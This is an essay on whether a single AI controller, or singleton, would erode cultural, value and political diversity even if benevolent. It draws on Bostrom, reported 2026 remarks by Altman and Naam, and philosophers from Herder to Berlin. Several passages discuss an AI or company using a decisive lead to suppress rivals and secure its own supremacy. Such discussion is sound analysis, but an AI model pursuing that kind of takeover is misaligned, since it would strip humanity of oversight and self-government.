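# Would a single AI controller destroy valuable human diversity, even if it were benevolent?

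## What is a singleton, and what diversity could it end?

A singleton is a world order in which one agency has the final say. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it to compare possible futures for humanity. A common objection to such an order is that its ruler might be cruel or incompetent, but even a well-meaning ruler could do great damage by reducing human diversity, if that diversity is valuable. Humanity has thousands of languages, nearly two hundred states and many incompatible ideas of how to live, and many philosophers and political theorists have long valued this variety.

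Artificial intelligence makes the objection practical because, as Bostrom pointed out, an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. That agency might be the AI itself. Here, *controller* means the agency at the top of a singleton, whether an AI or a group of people acting through one. A *benevolent controller* sincerely aims at the good of those it governs.

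### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defined a singleton as having "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers must include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations falls well short on both counts, since it cannot stop a great power from defying it and depends on contributions that members sometimes withhold. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

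Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allowed for singletons with no ruler. All advanced societies might come to hold the same fundamental values, and the societies and their shared values would together count as the agency. Or a self-enforcing moral code might spread. If the code requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and eventually everybody does. The result is a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does.

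A singleton may therefore look nothing like a tyranny, or even a government. Bostrom imagined a machine that guarantees security and performs a few other basic tasks while its subjects hardly notice it exists. Such a *minimal controller* enforces some background rules, such as a ban on war, and leaves other decisions to the people living under them.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also thought surveillance and mind-control technologies might make a singleton permanent. The breakup of empires weakens the evidence from this trend, and is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

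*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in *Palladium* magazine, disputes that a singleton is possible at all. It claims that minds and states hold together only while they face some outside resistance. A world ruler has no outside rival, so in the essay's view its armies, agencies and cities would start to compete with one another for autonomy. Its values would not stay fixed either, because a ruler that changes the world also changes the conditions under which its values made sense. The essay adds that results in mathematical logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, prevent any consistent system of calculation from fully modelling its own consequences.

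The logical results matter least, since a ruler can hold power without a proof that it always will. The point about internal factions is more serious and counts against Bostrom's permanent singleton, but it does much less to reassure anyone who cares about diversity. A controller that collapsed after a century could by then have ended many languages and religions, which its collapse would not restore.

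### Why anyone would want one

Bostrom's case for a good singleton rests on coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. He thought some of these problems might have no solution while many independent powers share the highest level of decision-making.

Arms races are the clearest example. Each state arms because it cannot trust the others not to, and all of them pay for it even if there is no war. A war with future weapons could cause extinction. A controller that nobody can challenge would remove the reason to arm.

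Another of Bostrom's examples is a race to colonise space. He drew on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that competing colonists would burn up the resources of the cosmos. A singleton could expand more slowly because it would have no competitors.

Bostrom also worried about extreme inequality. One state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He conceded that whoever gained this advantage might become a singleton, but argued that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

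Bostrom's last point concerned evolution. He saw no firm reason to think evolutionary pressure always pushes in a good direction, so unregulated competition might favour beings whose lives contain little worth having. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

These benefits would require giving up very different amounts of diversity. A minimal controller could plausibly stop an arms race by forbidding certain weapons, and could otherwise leave its subjects' customs alone. It is hard to see how a controller could steer evolution and stay minimal, because it would have to judge which kinds of people and societies may multiply, which is a judgment about the good life.

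Bostrom thought accepting a singleton was risky. If it turns bad, the whole civilization turns bad with it, and no outside society remains to correct it.

### Three kinds of variety

A controller might reduce several kinds of diversity, which do not always go together. Cultural diversity is variety in languages, religions, arts, manners and family customs. Diversity of values is variety in what people think most worth pursuing, and in how they choose when, say, liberty and equality conflict. Political diversity is variety in who makes the rules and how they make them.

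The loss of one kind of diversity is poor evidence that other kinds have been lost. Britain and Japan are both parliamentary democracies with a monarch, but their cultures are very different. North and South Korea inherited the same language and centuries of common history, but their political systems are very different. Two neighbours who live under the same laws and watch the same television may disagree completely about God, money and what they owe their parents. The world might therefore keep all its cuisines and rites under a single constitution. It might also have very little real disagreement left even if it were still divided into two hundred countries.

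Unlike diversity, which is the amount of variety, *pluralism* concerns who decides. Under pluralism, several groups decide independently and none has final authority over all the others.

A controller could divide the Earth into a thousand provinces, each with its own language, faith, marriage law and form of local government. Every ten years, it would review the provinces and change whatever it thought needed changing. Even if the controller were wise and changed little, this world would have no pluralism despite being more diverse than any in history, because the controller would decide whether each custom survived.

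Conversely, variety of values can disappear even if each society still governs itself, as in Bostrom's case of societies that arrive separately at the same values.

### The argument

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of value that could make either of these worth protecting. A thing has *instrumental value* if it is good for what it brings about, as medicine is good because it restores health. It has *intrinsic value* if it is good in itself; happiness is the usual example. A language might have both. It may preserve knowledge of local plants that nobody has written down elsewhere, and some people think its existence is good even if it preserves nothing useful.

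Whether diversity is valuable in itself or for its results matters more for a very capable controller than for a human government. If independent societies are valuable because they try different policies and learn from one another's mistakes, a controller that could find the best policies by itself would remove that reason for keeping them independent. If diversity is valuable in itself, better policies can't replace it, but its defenders have to explain how much it matters compared with saving lives or avoiding wars.

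The argument against even a benevolent controller has three premises:

1. Diversity, or pluralism, has value.
2. A single controller would reduce it, even if the controller were benevolent.
3. The gains from having a controller would not make up for the loss.

It follows that humanity would do better without a single AI controller. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that a controller has a drawback, as nearly every political arrangement does, so the conclusion also depends on premise 3.

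Because premise 1 uses the word "or", the argument can be about either pluralism or diversity. If it is about pluralism, premise 2 is true almost by definition, since a controller with final authority can overrule any group's decisions. A defender of premise 1 must then explain what is so good about independent decisions when a wiser decision is available. If the argument is about diversity, many people will grant premise 1 at once, but premise 2 becomes a prediction about how a controller would behave, which could be wrong. It would be a mistake to support premise 1 with examples of beautiful and varied cultures and then defend premise 2 by citing the definition of a singleton.

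The main replies dispute different premises. Anyone who believes that a single set of values is correct can reject premise 1 as it applies to values, because lasting disagreement about justice would then mean that somebody is still mistaken. A milder critic grants that such variety has some worth but disputes premise 3, arguing that moral agreement would be worth more. Critics concerned about communities that mistreat their own members want to narrow premise 1 so that it covers good forms of diversity but excludes long-standing cruel practices.

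One objection to premise 2 is that a benevolent controller would preserve diversity on purpose, for instance by maintaining many different societies under its rule, as Bostrom suggested. This answers the argument about diversity much better than the argument about pluralism. Premise 2 also needs a baseline. Languages are already dying out without a controller, so a controller would be responsible only for the difference between its world and the one people would otherwise have had.

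Bostrom's coordination problems count against premise 3 even for someone who cares only about diversity, because a war that killed everyone would end every culture.

### Altman and Naam in 2026

People who run AI companies now discuss these futures as practical options. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described to his employees three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The report drew on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. The journalist 龙 summarized the report in detail in Chinese in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*.

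One proposal is an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, but with the job of enforcing AI safety standards. Altman leaned towards this. He called the second proposal the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It would merge the main AI laboratories, or pool what they produce, in an institution like the physics centre CERN, and supply new models to participating countries. He called the third the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, the first company whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting wealth to cut every rival off from computing power and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."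 According to 龙, he included it only for completeness and said that OpenAI had to decide within a year which path to promote.

Only the Eliezer plan comes close to a singleton, and even there the company would have to overpower governments as well as competitors. An inspectorate would have authority over only one activity, and states can leave such arrangements, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The Demis plan is harder to classify because the participating governments would stay legally independent but would all rely on one supplier for the most capable AI.

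Altman had given his reasons in public before. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that a future in which people hold power "in a decentralized way" would be much better than one in which a few companies control superintelligence. In a podcast interview that October, quoted by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*, he said he preferred "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to a single vast one. In Parekh's paraphrase, Altman's reason was that society is robust because many people keep each other in check.

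On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not name the first limit, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. Altman also has a stake in the matter, since he leads one of the few companies that could carry out the plan he rejects, and he told the same employees that OpenAI must not fall behind.

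In July 2026, the technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam contrasted two futures. In the "Singleton" future, safety comes from one extremely powerful AI, built by the most trustworthy people, who also happened to build theirs first. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from many users and systems checking one another. Naam argued that plural societies have been more resilient and done more for well-being and freedom, and that over-concentration of power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He wrote that anyone who says AI is an exception has the burden of proof.

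Naam's terms do not quite match Bostrom's, because Naam was counting AI systems and the people who can use them, while Bostrom was asking where final authority lies. A single world government could license a thousand competing models and still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

The historical evidence is also limited, because the dictatorships of the twentieth century were not benevolent and each had rivals abroad. Their record is a strong warning about concentrated power but only indirect evidence of what a well-meaning controller would do. A reader who commented on the post objected that diversity is not automatically good, and asked Naam to picture a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

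In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview from November, Naam (2026) said he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk", so he allowed that premise 3 could fail. His defence of a plural world, like most of Altman's, is instrumental: many independent powers are good because they keep people safe and free. Neither relied on the idea that the world would be poorer for losing a culture even if everyone in it ended up safer and better off.

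## Is cultural diversity valuable in itself?

Some philosophers think the loss of a culture is bad even if it leaves nobody worse off. They disagree about why, and their reasons imply quite different limits on what a controller may do.

### Herder, Nozick and Cohen

The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder thought that people flourish only as members of a particular people. In his *Materials for the Philosophy of the History of Mankind* (1784), he wrote that a people's language contains its whole world of thought, including its history and religion. Peoples with different languages, climates and traditions therefore think and live differently, and find happiness in different things. The encyclopedia article *Johann Gottfried Herder* quotes him as saying that each nationality "contains its centre of happiness within itself". If so, an outsider has no fair standard for ranking peoples,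 and when one disappears no other can take its place. In *Materials*, Herder also compared a people to a plant and called an empire of a hundred peoples forced together "a monstrosity".

This does more to explain why peoples differ than why their differences are good. If each people has its own standard, it is unclear by what standard a hundred peoples are better than one. Herder could appeal to Providence, which he praised for separating the nations by seas, mountains and languages. David Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, finds the intrinsic value of diversity especially hard to defend without believing in some such purpose. The comparison with plants is also doubtful, because peoples constantly borrow foods, gods and alphabets from one another, and Yeats and Joyce wrote major works in English, the language of Ireland's conquerors.

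The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered a reason to value diversity that doesn't depend on Providence. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981; reviewed in the magazine Reason as *Explaining Nozick*, 1982), he proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which depends on how diverse its parts are and how tightly they hang together. If either stays the same, increasing the other makes the thing more valuable. A good symphony has plenty of both, while a junkyard lacks unity and a blank wall lacks variety.

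On Nozick's theory, having many cultures makes humanity more valuable only if something connects them. A hundred peoples who had never heard of one another would have variety but little unity. Trade, translation and intermarriage could connect them, but so could a world government. A controller that preserved every culture and coordinated them well might therefore increase the value Nozick had in mind.

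In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, argued for a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. One reason he gave is that a thing can matter to someone because of a shared history, as a wedding ring does. Another is that people should accept some of what they are given instead of reshaping everything. But Cohen was mainly interested in what he called particular value, the value a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is.

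Suppose a sculptor happily destroys a fine statue because making a slightly better one requires it. Cohen thought this sculptor treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty. If the statue is valuable in itself, there is reason to regret its destruction as well as any loss of beauty. Ralf Bader, in a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, formalizes the resulting rule. Replacement is right only if the new thing's value exceeds the old thing's by more than the extra weight the old thing gets for being the particular thing it is. If a culture has a value of 100 and an extra weight of 10, a controller should not replace it with one worth 105 but should replace it with one worth 120. As Bader points out, Cohen left open how to determine the extra weight, so we cannot use his rule to work out how large a gain would justify ending a real culture.

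Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but doubts that this rules out replacing them. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has a reason to keep it when a slightly better one is available. Nebel also imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college Cohen wanted to preserve, changes radically and, among other things, becomes a Christian rock label. Provided the new institution has some value, Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep it as it is and no reason to restore the old college. Likewise, if a controller merged the world's cultures, the merged culture would be the existing valuable thing, and Cohen's principle would give a reason to preserve it.

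### Cultures as goods for their members

Many political philosophers value cultures for the benefits they bring people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka began with autonomy, a person's ability to choose how to live. Choosing requires options, which cultures supply and make meaningful. Becoming a monk or a barrister makes sense only where other people understand what such a life involves. Culture also supports self-respect, which depends partly on how others regard one's group.

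This shows only that everyone needs some culture, and members of a dying culture could perhaps join another. Kymlicka replied that people find it very hard to give up their own. Minorities are therefore at an unfair disadvantage if the majority can take its culture for granted and they cannot.

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz described how people benefit from belonging to what they called encompassing groups, such as nations, tribes and some religious communities. The culture of such a group shapes its members' work, leisure and family life, and its members recognise one another as belonging. They do not have to achieve anything to belong. In Margalit and Raz's example, someone can be an Irishman without making the effort it takes to be a good one. This security matters to people's well-being, and so does respect for the group, because people suffer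 when others ridicule or persecute it. But Margalit and Raz held that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals.

On both accounts, a culture is valuable to the people living in it. Since children can grow up in any culture, a controller could merge two cultures over several generations without taking anything from the children. It might still harm their grandparents because, as Margalit and Raz pointed out, members of a decaying culture have fewer and less attractive options.

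### Two worlds

Imagine two worlds with ten billion people each, all equally happy. In Uniform, everyone shares one language, religion and way of life. Varied has a hundred cultures of a hundred million people each. Nobody in either world is lonely or oppressed, and everyone has a decent choice of careers, friends and pastimes.

If only happiness matters, the two worlds are equally good. Kymlicka's argument gives no reason to prefer Varied, because the people of Uniform also have meaningful options and a culture of their own. Margalit and Raz's argument doesn't favor Varied over Uniform either, because people there also belong securely to their culture. Contact with foreign cultures might enrich people's lives, but by stipulation the people of Varied are no happier for it.

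Herder would presumably prefer Varied, which has a hundred forms of human life instead of one. Varied is also better on Nozick's theory if its cultures are well connected and together contain more variety than Uniform's single culture.

Cohen's principle protects whichever world already exists, so it protects diversity only where there already is some. Under this principle, if Varied exists, nobody should turn it into Uniform for a small gain in happiness. But if Uniform exists, the same principle protects its one culture from being broken up into a hundred.

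William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that well-being of a given type adds less and less to a world's value as the amount of it grows. In a simplified version, which leaves out MacAskill's refinement that each experience also counts towards similar types, an amount *x* of well-being of one type adds *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose each world has 100 units of well-being. If all 100 units in Uniform are of one type, its value is 100/101, or about 0.99. If Varied has one unit of each of a hundred types, each unit adds 1/2, for a total of 50.

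The size of this gap means little, because MacAskill chose the function to make the arithmetic easy. In his full theory, near-duplicates lose little value until there are very many of them. His types are also types of experience rather than cultures, so Uniform might contain thousands of them, and the hundred cultures of Varied might differ mainly in a few kinds of experience, such as food.

We could add to Varied a culture in which a warrior caste keeps hereditary slaves and stages their deaths as entertainment. It would have epic poetry and an elaborate etiquette unlike anything elsewhere. If only the number of cultures mattered, adding it would improve Varied.

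Margalit and Raz wrote that when a culture is based on exploitation, the case for protecting it weakens and may disappear altogether. Kymlicka's reasons for valuing culture also count against the new culture, since it gives its slaves neither choices nor respect. If only happiness matters, the new culture is objectionable when the slaves' misery outweighs their masters' enjoyment, but not when the slaves have learned to be content.

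Herder also has trouble with contented slaves, because he ruled out judging a people's happiness by foreign standards. Nozick's theory has a different problem, because a cruel society can be both distinctive and tightly unified. A defender could answer that slavery destroys unity in the slaves' own lives, but would then have to show that this loss always outweighs the value of the society's unity and distinctiveness.

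Cohen's principle might protect the poetry and etiquette, but not the slavery, which has no value to conserve. Bader asks whether there should also be a bias in favour of destroying existing bad things. If destroying an existing evil were a gain in its own right, people could keep replacing each evil with a slightly worse one and count every step as an improvement while the world became miserable.

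The default version of MacAskill's saturation view subtracts suffering the same way it adds happiness, which implies that varied tortures are worse than the same amount of uniform torture. In *The Saturation View Some Responses*, he reports mixed intuitions about this implication and suggests the theory could treat all suffering as one type.

### Objections to valuing diversity for its own sake

The cruel culture illustrates a general problem, which is that variety among bad things is not good. Nobody would welcome a new disease because it was unlike the others. The best reply is that variety adds value only among things that are already good. MacAskill's principle, for instance, is about a wide range of excellent lives. It is not odd for a value to depend on other values in this way, since skill is usually admirable but makes a torturer worse.

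The problem with this reply is that somebody must judge which cultures are good enough, and a benevolent controller might well think itself the best judge. It would be right to end the slavery. But it might then intervene in cultures that are merely strict, or unhappy by its own measure, and the principle that good variety is valuable does not specify where it should stop.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected to valuing cultures apart from the people in them. In a chapter published in Romanian as *Abuzul culturii*, "The Abuse of Culture", he argued that saying "it is part of my culture" describes a practice without justifying it. He also rejected the ideas that a culture is an organic whole and that all cultures have equal value. The philosopher Simon Cushing agrees with Barry and adds that a culture has power structures, which must be open to criticism. Appeals to the culture's value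 can protect whoever is in charge from that criticism.

These points count strongly against Herder, whose comparison of a people to a plant makes criticism of its customs look like damage to a living thing. They count less against the modest claim that a culture can have some value of its own. A cathedral may be valuable in itself without having rights, and nobody may force children to repair it. Similarly, the value of a language could be a reason to fund dictionaries and schools, but not to punish people who stop speaking it.

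Another objection is that only a spectator benefits from diversity. A traveller or a philosopher imagining both worlds might enjoy all hundred cultures of Varied, but a farmer there may know only her own. MacAskill's critic Elliott Thornley made a version of this objection, arguing that if everyone in a uniform world lives the best possible life, making that world more varied would leave some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent* (2026) argues that anyone who values a pattern nobody experiences has invented a person to enjoy it.

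Before that exchange began, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had denied, in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), that the value of diversity depends mainly on a spectator, even an imaginary one. He asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody on Earth will ever see or affect. He expects that most people would hope it has varied life, including intelligent beings with different values and ideas. He admits that he has only described this intuition vividly, not argued for it.

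MacAskill replied to Thornley that if things can be valuable only when they benefit someone, then art, knowledge and nature have no intrinsic value either. He added that most people offered an extremely long life would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. If variety is good within a life, perhaps it is also good across lives.

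The comparison between one life and many is weak, because a person who lives a varied life experiences the variety, while each person in Varied experiences only a small part of the variety there. Schwitzgebel's planet is better evidence, though someone who imagines it is still looking at it from outside. People may also favour variety because it is often useful, and keep favouring it even in examples where it is stipulated not to be. These intuitions give some support to the view that variety among good cultures is valuable in itself, but they do not support giving up many lives, or much happiness, for it.

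### Which version counts against a benevolent controller?

Cohen's principle and the value of good variety would both count against a controller merging the world's cultures because a common one would be slightly better for everybody. They would not outweigh a very large gain, such as preventing a war that might kill everyone, and they do not count against a controller that leaves all the cultures in place.

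If variety is valuable, that might even be a reason to have a controller. MacAskill suggests that if everyone separately chose the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one, even though they would all prefer a varied world. They would need some way to coordinate, and a controller could provide it.

Margalit and Raz's view is also compatible with having a controller. They argued that people can express their membership of a group in politics even when they share a state with other groups, so self-government is valuable mainly as protection against persecution, neglect or contempt, rather than in itself. A benevolent controller would try to prevent these harms, but good intentions might not be enough. Margalit and Raz warned that a group that feels persecuted may suffer many of the ills of real persecution, even if it is mistaken.

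Anyone who objects to a controller that keeps every culture has to claim that a culture's value depends partly on who makes it. Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, discusses the related idea that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its history. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for treating variety as a map to fill in, and argues that its value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about. On this view, a hundred cultures that a controller selected and maintained would be worth less than the same hundred carried on by their own members. Only this version of the case for diversity counts against a benevolent controller even if no culture disappears, and it is a case for pluralism more than for diversity. It counts much less against a minimal controller,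 whose subjects would still make their cultures themselves.

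## Can one controller choose well among values that cannot be ranked?

A controller that left every culture in place would still have to settle disputes between them and decide what to do when a law served one good at the expense of another. Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, thought that such conflicts often have no best answer, in which case even a very wise controller could not find one. His view, known as *value pluralism*, is that there are several basic goods, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. It takes a further argument to get from value pluralism to political pluralism, which concerns who decides.

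### Berlin's argument

Berlin began with *monism*, the view he opposed. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 lecture printed in The New York Review of Books, he traced it to three assumptions: that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together like a jigsaw puzzle. He found these assumptions in Plato, in the Enlightenment, and in Hegel and Marx, who postponed the harmony to the end of history.

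Reading Machiavelli led Berlin to conclude that two sets of genuine virtues might be impossible to combine. Machiavelli did not condemn the Christian virtues, but he wanted a state like the Roman Republic, with brave, proud and patriotic citizens, and he saw that people who practise Christian humility would never build one.

Berlin's own view starts from the fact that people pursue many things for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice, mercy, knowledge and happiness. These goods conflict. Strict justice leaves little room for mercy, and Berlin gives the example in *The Great Ideas* (2022) that knowing you have an incurable disease makes you neither happier nor freer. A monist can accept this and still hold that some formula settles every conflict, perhaps by adding up happiness. Berlin's central claim, as the political theorist George Crowder (2017) explains in *The Philosophy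 of History*, is that no such formula exists, because each basic good is valuable in its own terms and does not translate into any other. Even a well-judged choice can therefore bring a loss that nothing makes up for.

Berlin denied that value pluralism was relativism. For a relativist, values are like tastes: if I prefer coffee and you prefer champagne, there is nothing more to discuss. Berlin thought people could both understand and criticise the values of distant societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he held that the first obligation when values conflict is to avoid extremes of suffering. Value pluralism is therefore no objection to a controller that stops massacres.

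Berlin thought the idea of a final harmony, in which people realise every genuine good together, was both dangerous and incoherent. He saw danger in it because, if perfection is possible, no sacrifice seems too great, and there is "surely no limit to the number of eggs" one may break for such an omelette. The idea is incoherent, in his view, because some goods exclude each other by their nature, as the benefits of single life exclude those of marriage, so no amount of progress could bring them all together.

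The danger exists even if the controller is benevolent, since people who harm others for the sake of a perfect society usually mean well. It is much smaller if the controller doubts its own plan for society or refuses on principle to do certain things to people. The charge of incoherence is strongest against a single life or a single state. No state can be both Machiavelli's Rome and a community of Christian pacifists, but a world with two states can contain both. If Berlin is right, this is a reason to want more than one kind of society.

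Berlin came closest to describing a benevolent controller in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture. He imagined a ruler who believes that all rational purposes fit into one pattern. When someone disobeys, this ruler concludes that the person must be irrational, and that he is only forcing them to do what they would want if they were wiser. Berlin called the result "despotism, albeit by the best or the wisest". If value pluralism is right, the purposes of rational people can clash, so disagreeing with the ruler does not prove that someone is irrational.

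### Options that no single scale can rank

Goods are *incompatible* when nobody can have all of them in full. They may still be easy to rank, as when a traveller who cannot be in two cities at once knows which she prefers. Two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, so they cannot both be placed on a single scale. They are *incomparable* when no positive relation of value holds between them. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, though some philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably.

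One of those philosophers is Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either. This is the *small-improvement argument*, and its general form is:

1. *A* is neither better nor worse than *B*.
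2. *A*+ is better than *A*.
3. *A*+ is not better than *B*.
4. Therefore *A* and *B* are not equally good, since anything better than *A* would then be better than *B*.

No complete *utility function* can represent these judgements. Such a function, *u*, gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options and the same number for equally good ones. Since neither *A* nor *B* is better, neither can have the higher number, so *u*(*A*) must equal *u*(*B*). Since *A*+ is better than *A*, *u*(*A*+) must be greater than *u*(*A*), and so greater than *u*(*B*). The function then ranks *A*+ above *B*, which contradicts step 3.

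A set of functions can represent these values better than a single function can. Each function gives the goods a different, reasonable weighting, and one option counts as better than another only if every function ranks it higher. All the functions may rank *A*+ above *A*, while some rank both above *B* and others rank both below it.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but argues that the two may still be comparable. She calls this fourth relation being *on a par*. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, using an imagined row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a thoroughly bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the row cannot make comparable artists incomparable,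 so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument is not conclusive, since similar reasoning seems to show that removing grains one at a time never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

If Chang is right, a controller could rationally choose either of two social orders that were on a par, but could not choose rationally between incomparable ones. Raz held that reason supports either option even when the two are incomparable. Chang also thinks that a person choosing between options on a par can commit herself to one and so create a new reason to stay with it. A controller that chose for a whole region would make this commitment for people who had never made it themselves.

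Other philosophers deny that anything is incommensurable. Some think that either one career is better or the two are equal, but we know too little to tell which. Others, such as John Broome, think that "better" is a vague word like "bald", so it is sometimes indeterminate which option is better.

This dispute matters a great deal if the controller is far more intelligent than people. Such a controller might be able to rank the options if ignorance is the whole problem, but knowing more facts won't resolve vagueness or incommensurability, just as counting hairs does not settle a borderline case of baldness. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would achieve by each option. This seems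 plausible, though an opponent could answer that the student would still not know how much each outcome mattered.

### Two regions and two social orders

Suppose a controller governs two regions. The North has an Open order, in which people choose their careers, spouses and beliefs, and often move far from their families. The South has a Rooted order, in which people inherit duties to family and village, choose much less and are rarely lonely. Both regions are peaceful and decent.

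Suppose each order has a score out of ten for liberty and another for belonging. These scores make the structure easier to see, though Berlin would have distrusted them. Suppose also that liberty can reasonably receive anything from 40% to 60% of the weight, and belonging the rest.

| Order | Liberty | Belonging | Total if liberty counts 40% | Total if liberty counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
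| Open, slightly improved | 8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Rooted | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Open and Rooted are incommensurable because which scores higher depends on the weighting. The improved Open order scores higher than the original on every weighting, but not higher than Rooted on every weighting. A large enough improvement, such as raising belonging in the Open order to 6, would make Open score higher than Rooted throughout the range.

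Now the controller considers giving both regions the same order. If we add the regions' scores, keeping both orders yields 12 whether liberty counts for 40% or 60%. Open everywhere yields 11.2 at 40% and 12.8 at 60%, while Rooted everywhere yields 12.8 at 40% and 11.2 at 60%. No policy scores highest on every weighting, so the fact that the values cannot be ranked allows the controller to keep both orders but does not by itself require it to.

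Replacing a way of life disrupts families and makes skills useless, and this harm can decide whether the change is worthwhile. If the harm is more than 0.8 on the same scale, keeping both orders is the better choice under every weighting. But a patient controller might convert a region over several generations with very little harm.

Crowder makes a separate argument that value pluralists should take the full range of basic goods seriously and downgrade one only for good reason. He was writing about goods within a society, but the principle also applies to a world. A world with both orders has a great deal of liberty and belonging, though in different places, while a uniform world would have much less of one of them.

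A controller that ruled for centuries could also make a region worse off through a series of defensible choices, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with career changes. Suppose the controller replaces the improved Open order with Rooted, which is no worse. A century later it replaces Rooted with the original Open order, which is no worse than Rooted. The region now has a worse order than it started with. Broome answers that choosing Rooted over the improved Open order already meant choosing it over anything less good than that order, so the later change means repudiating the earlier decision. A controller could avoid the problem by treating its past decisions as binding.

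A single controller could obtain the same total of 12 by recognising that neither order is better and leaving both alone, so two decision-makers are not required. Value pluralism is an objection to a controller that believes it has found the one right way to live, but not to one that agrees with Berlin that some values cannot be ranked.

Berlin did have an argument against even that controller. *Two Concepts of Liberty* describes paternalism as an insult to people determined to make their own lives. They may prefer to be "bullied and misgoverned" by one of their own than to be treated well by a remote superior who does not recognise them as equals. Berlin thought this desire for recognition was close to the desire for liberty but distinct from it. The desire for recognition would count against a controller even if value pluralism were false and every good could be ranked on a single scale.

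### Gray against Crowder

Berlin was a liberal who thought value pluralism gave people a reason not to impose a supposedly right answer by force. The political philosopher John Gray accepts value pluralism but argues that it undermines liberalism. In his view, if liberty has no general priority over other goods, a society that ranks it lower need not be mistaken, and liberal institutions are justified only where a liberal tradition already exists.

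Crowder concedes that the values all societies share are too general to justify liberalism, since a society could ban slavery and arbitrary killing without being liberal. He relies more on context. Nobody can rank justice and loyalty once and for all, but a judge should put justice first, and a parent at her child's football match should put loyalty first. Similarly, he thinks modern conditions have made freedom more valuable, because people who no longer struggle to survive can look for more from life. He adds that liberal institutions let people pursue a wider range of goods than the alternatives, and that people who must choose between incommensurable goods need to be able to think for themselves.

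This is a good case for variety within a society, but a weaker one for making every society liberal. If the controller in the example made the South liberal, Southerners would have more options, but the world would lose its only Rooted order. A controller that followed Crowder might make that trade. One that followed Gray would leave the South alone, and would find it harder to object if Southern traditions became harsh.

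Gray and Crowder both assume that value pluralism is true. Crowder admits he knows of no conclusive argument for it, because further experience and reflection might resolve conflicts that now look permanent. He still considers it a safe bet, because philosophers have found no convincing formula for resolving such conflicts in more than two thousand years, and because people feel real loss even when they are confident they chose well.

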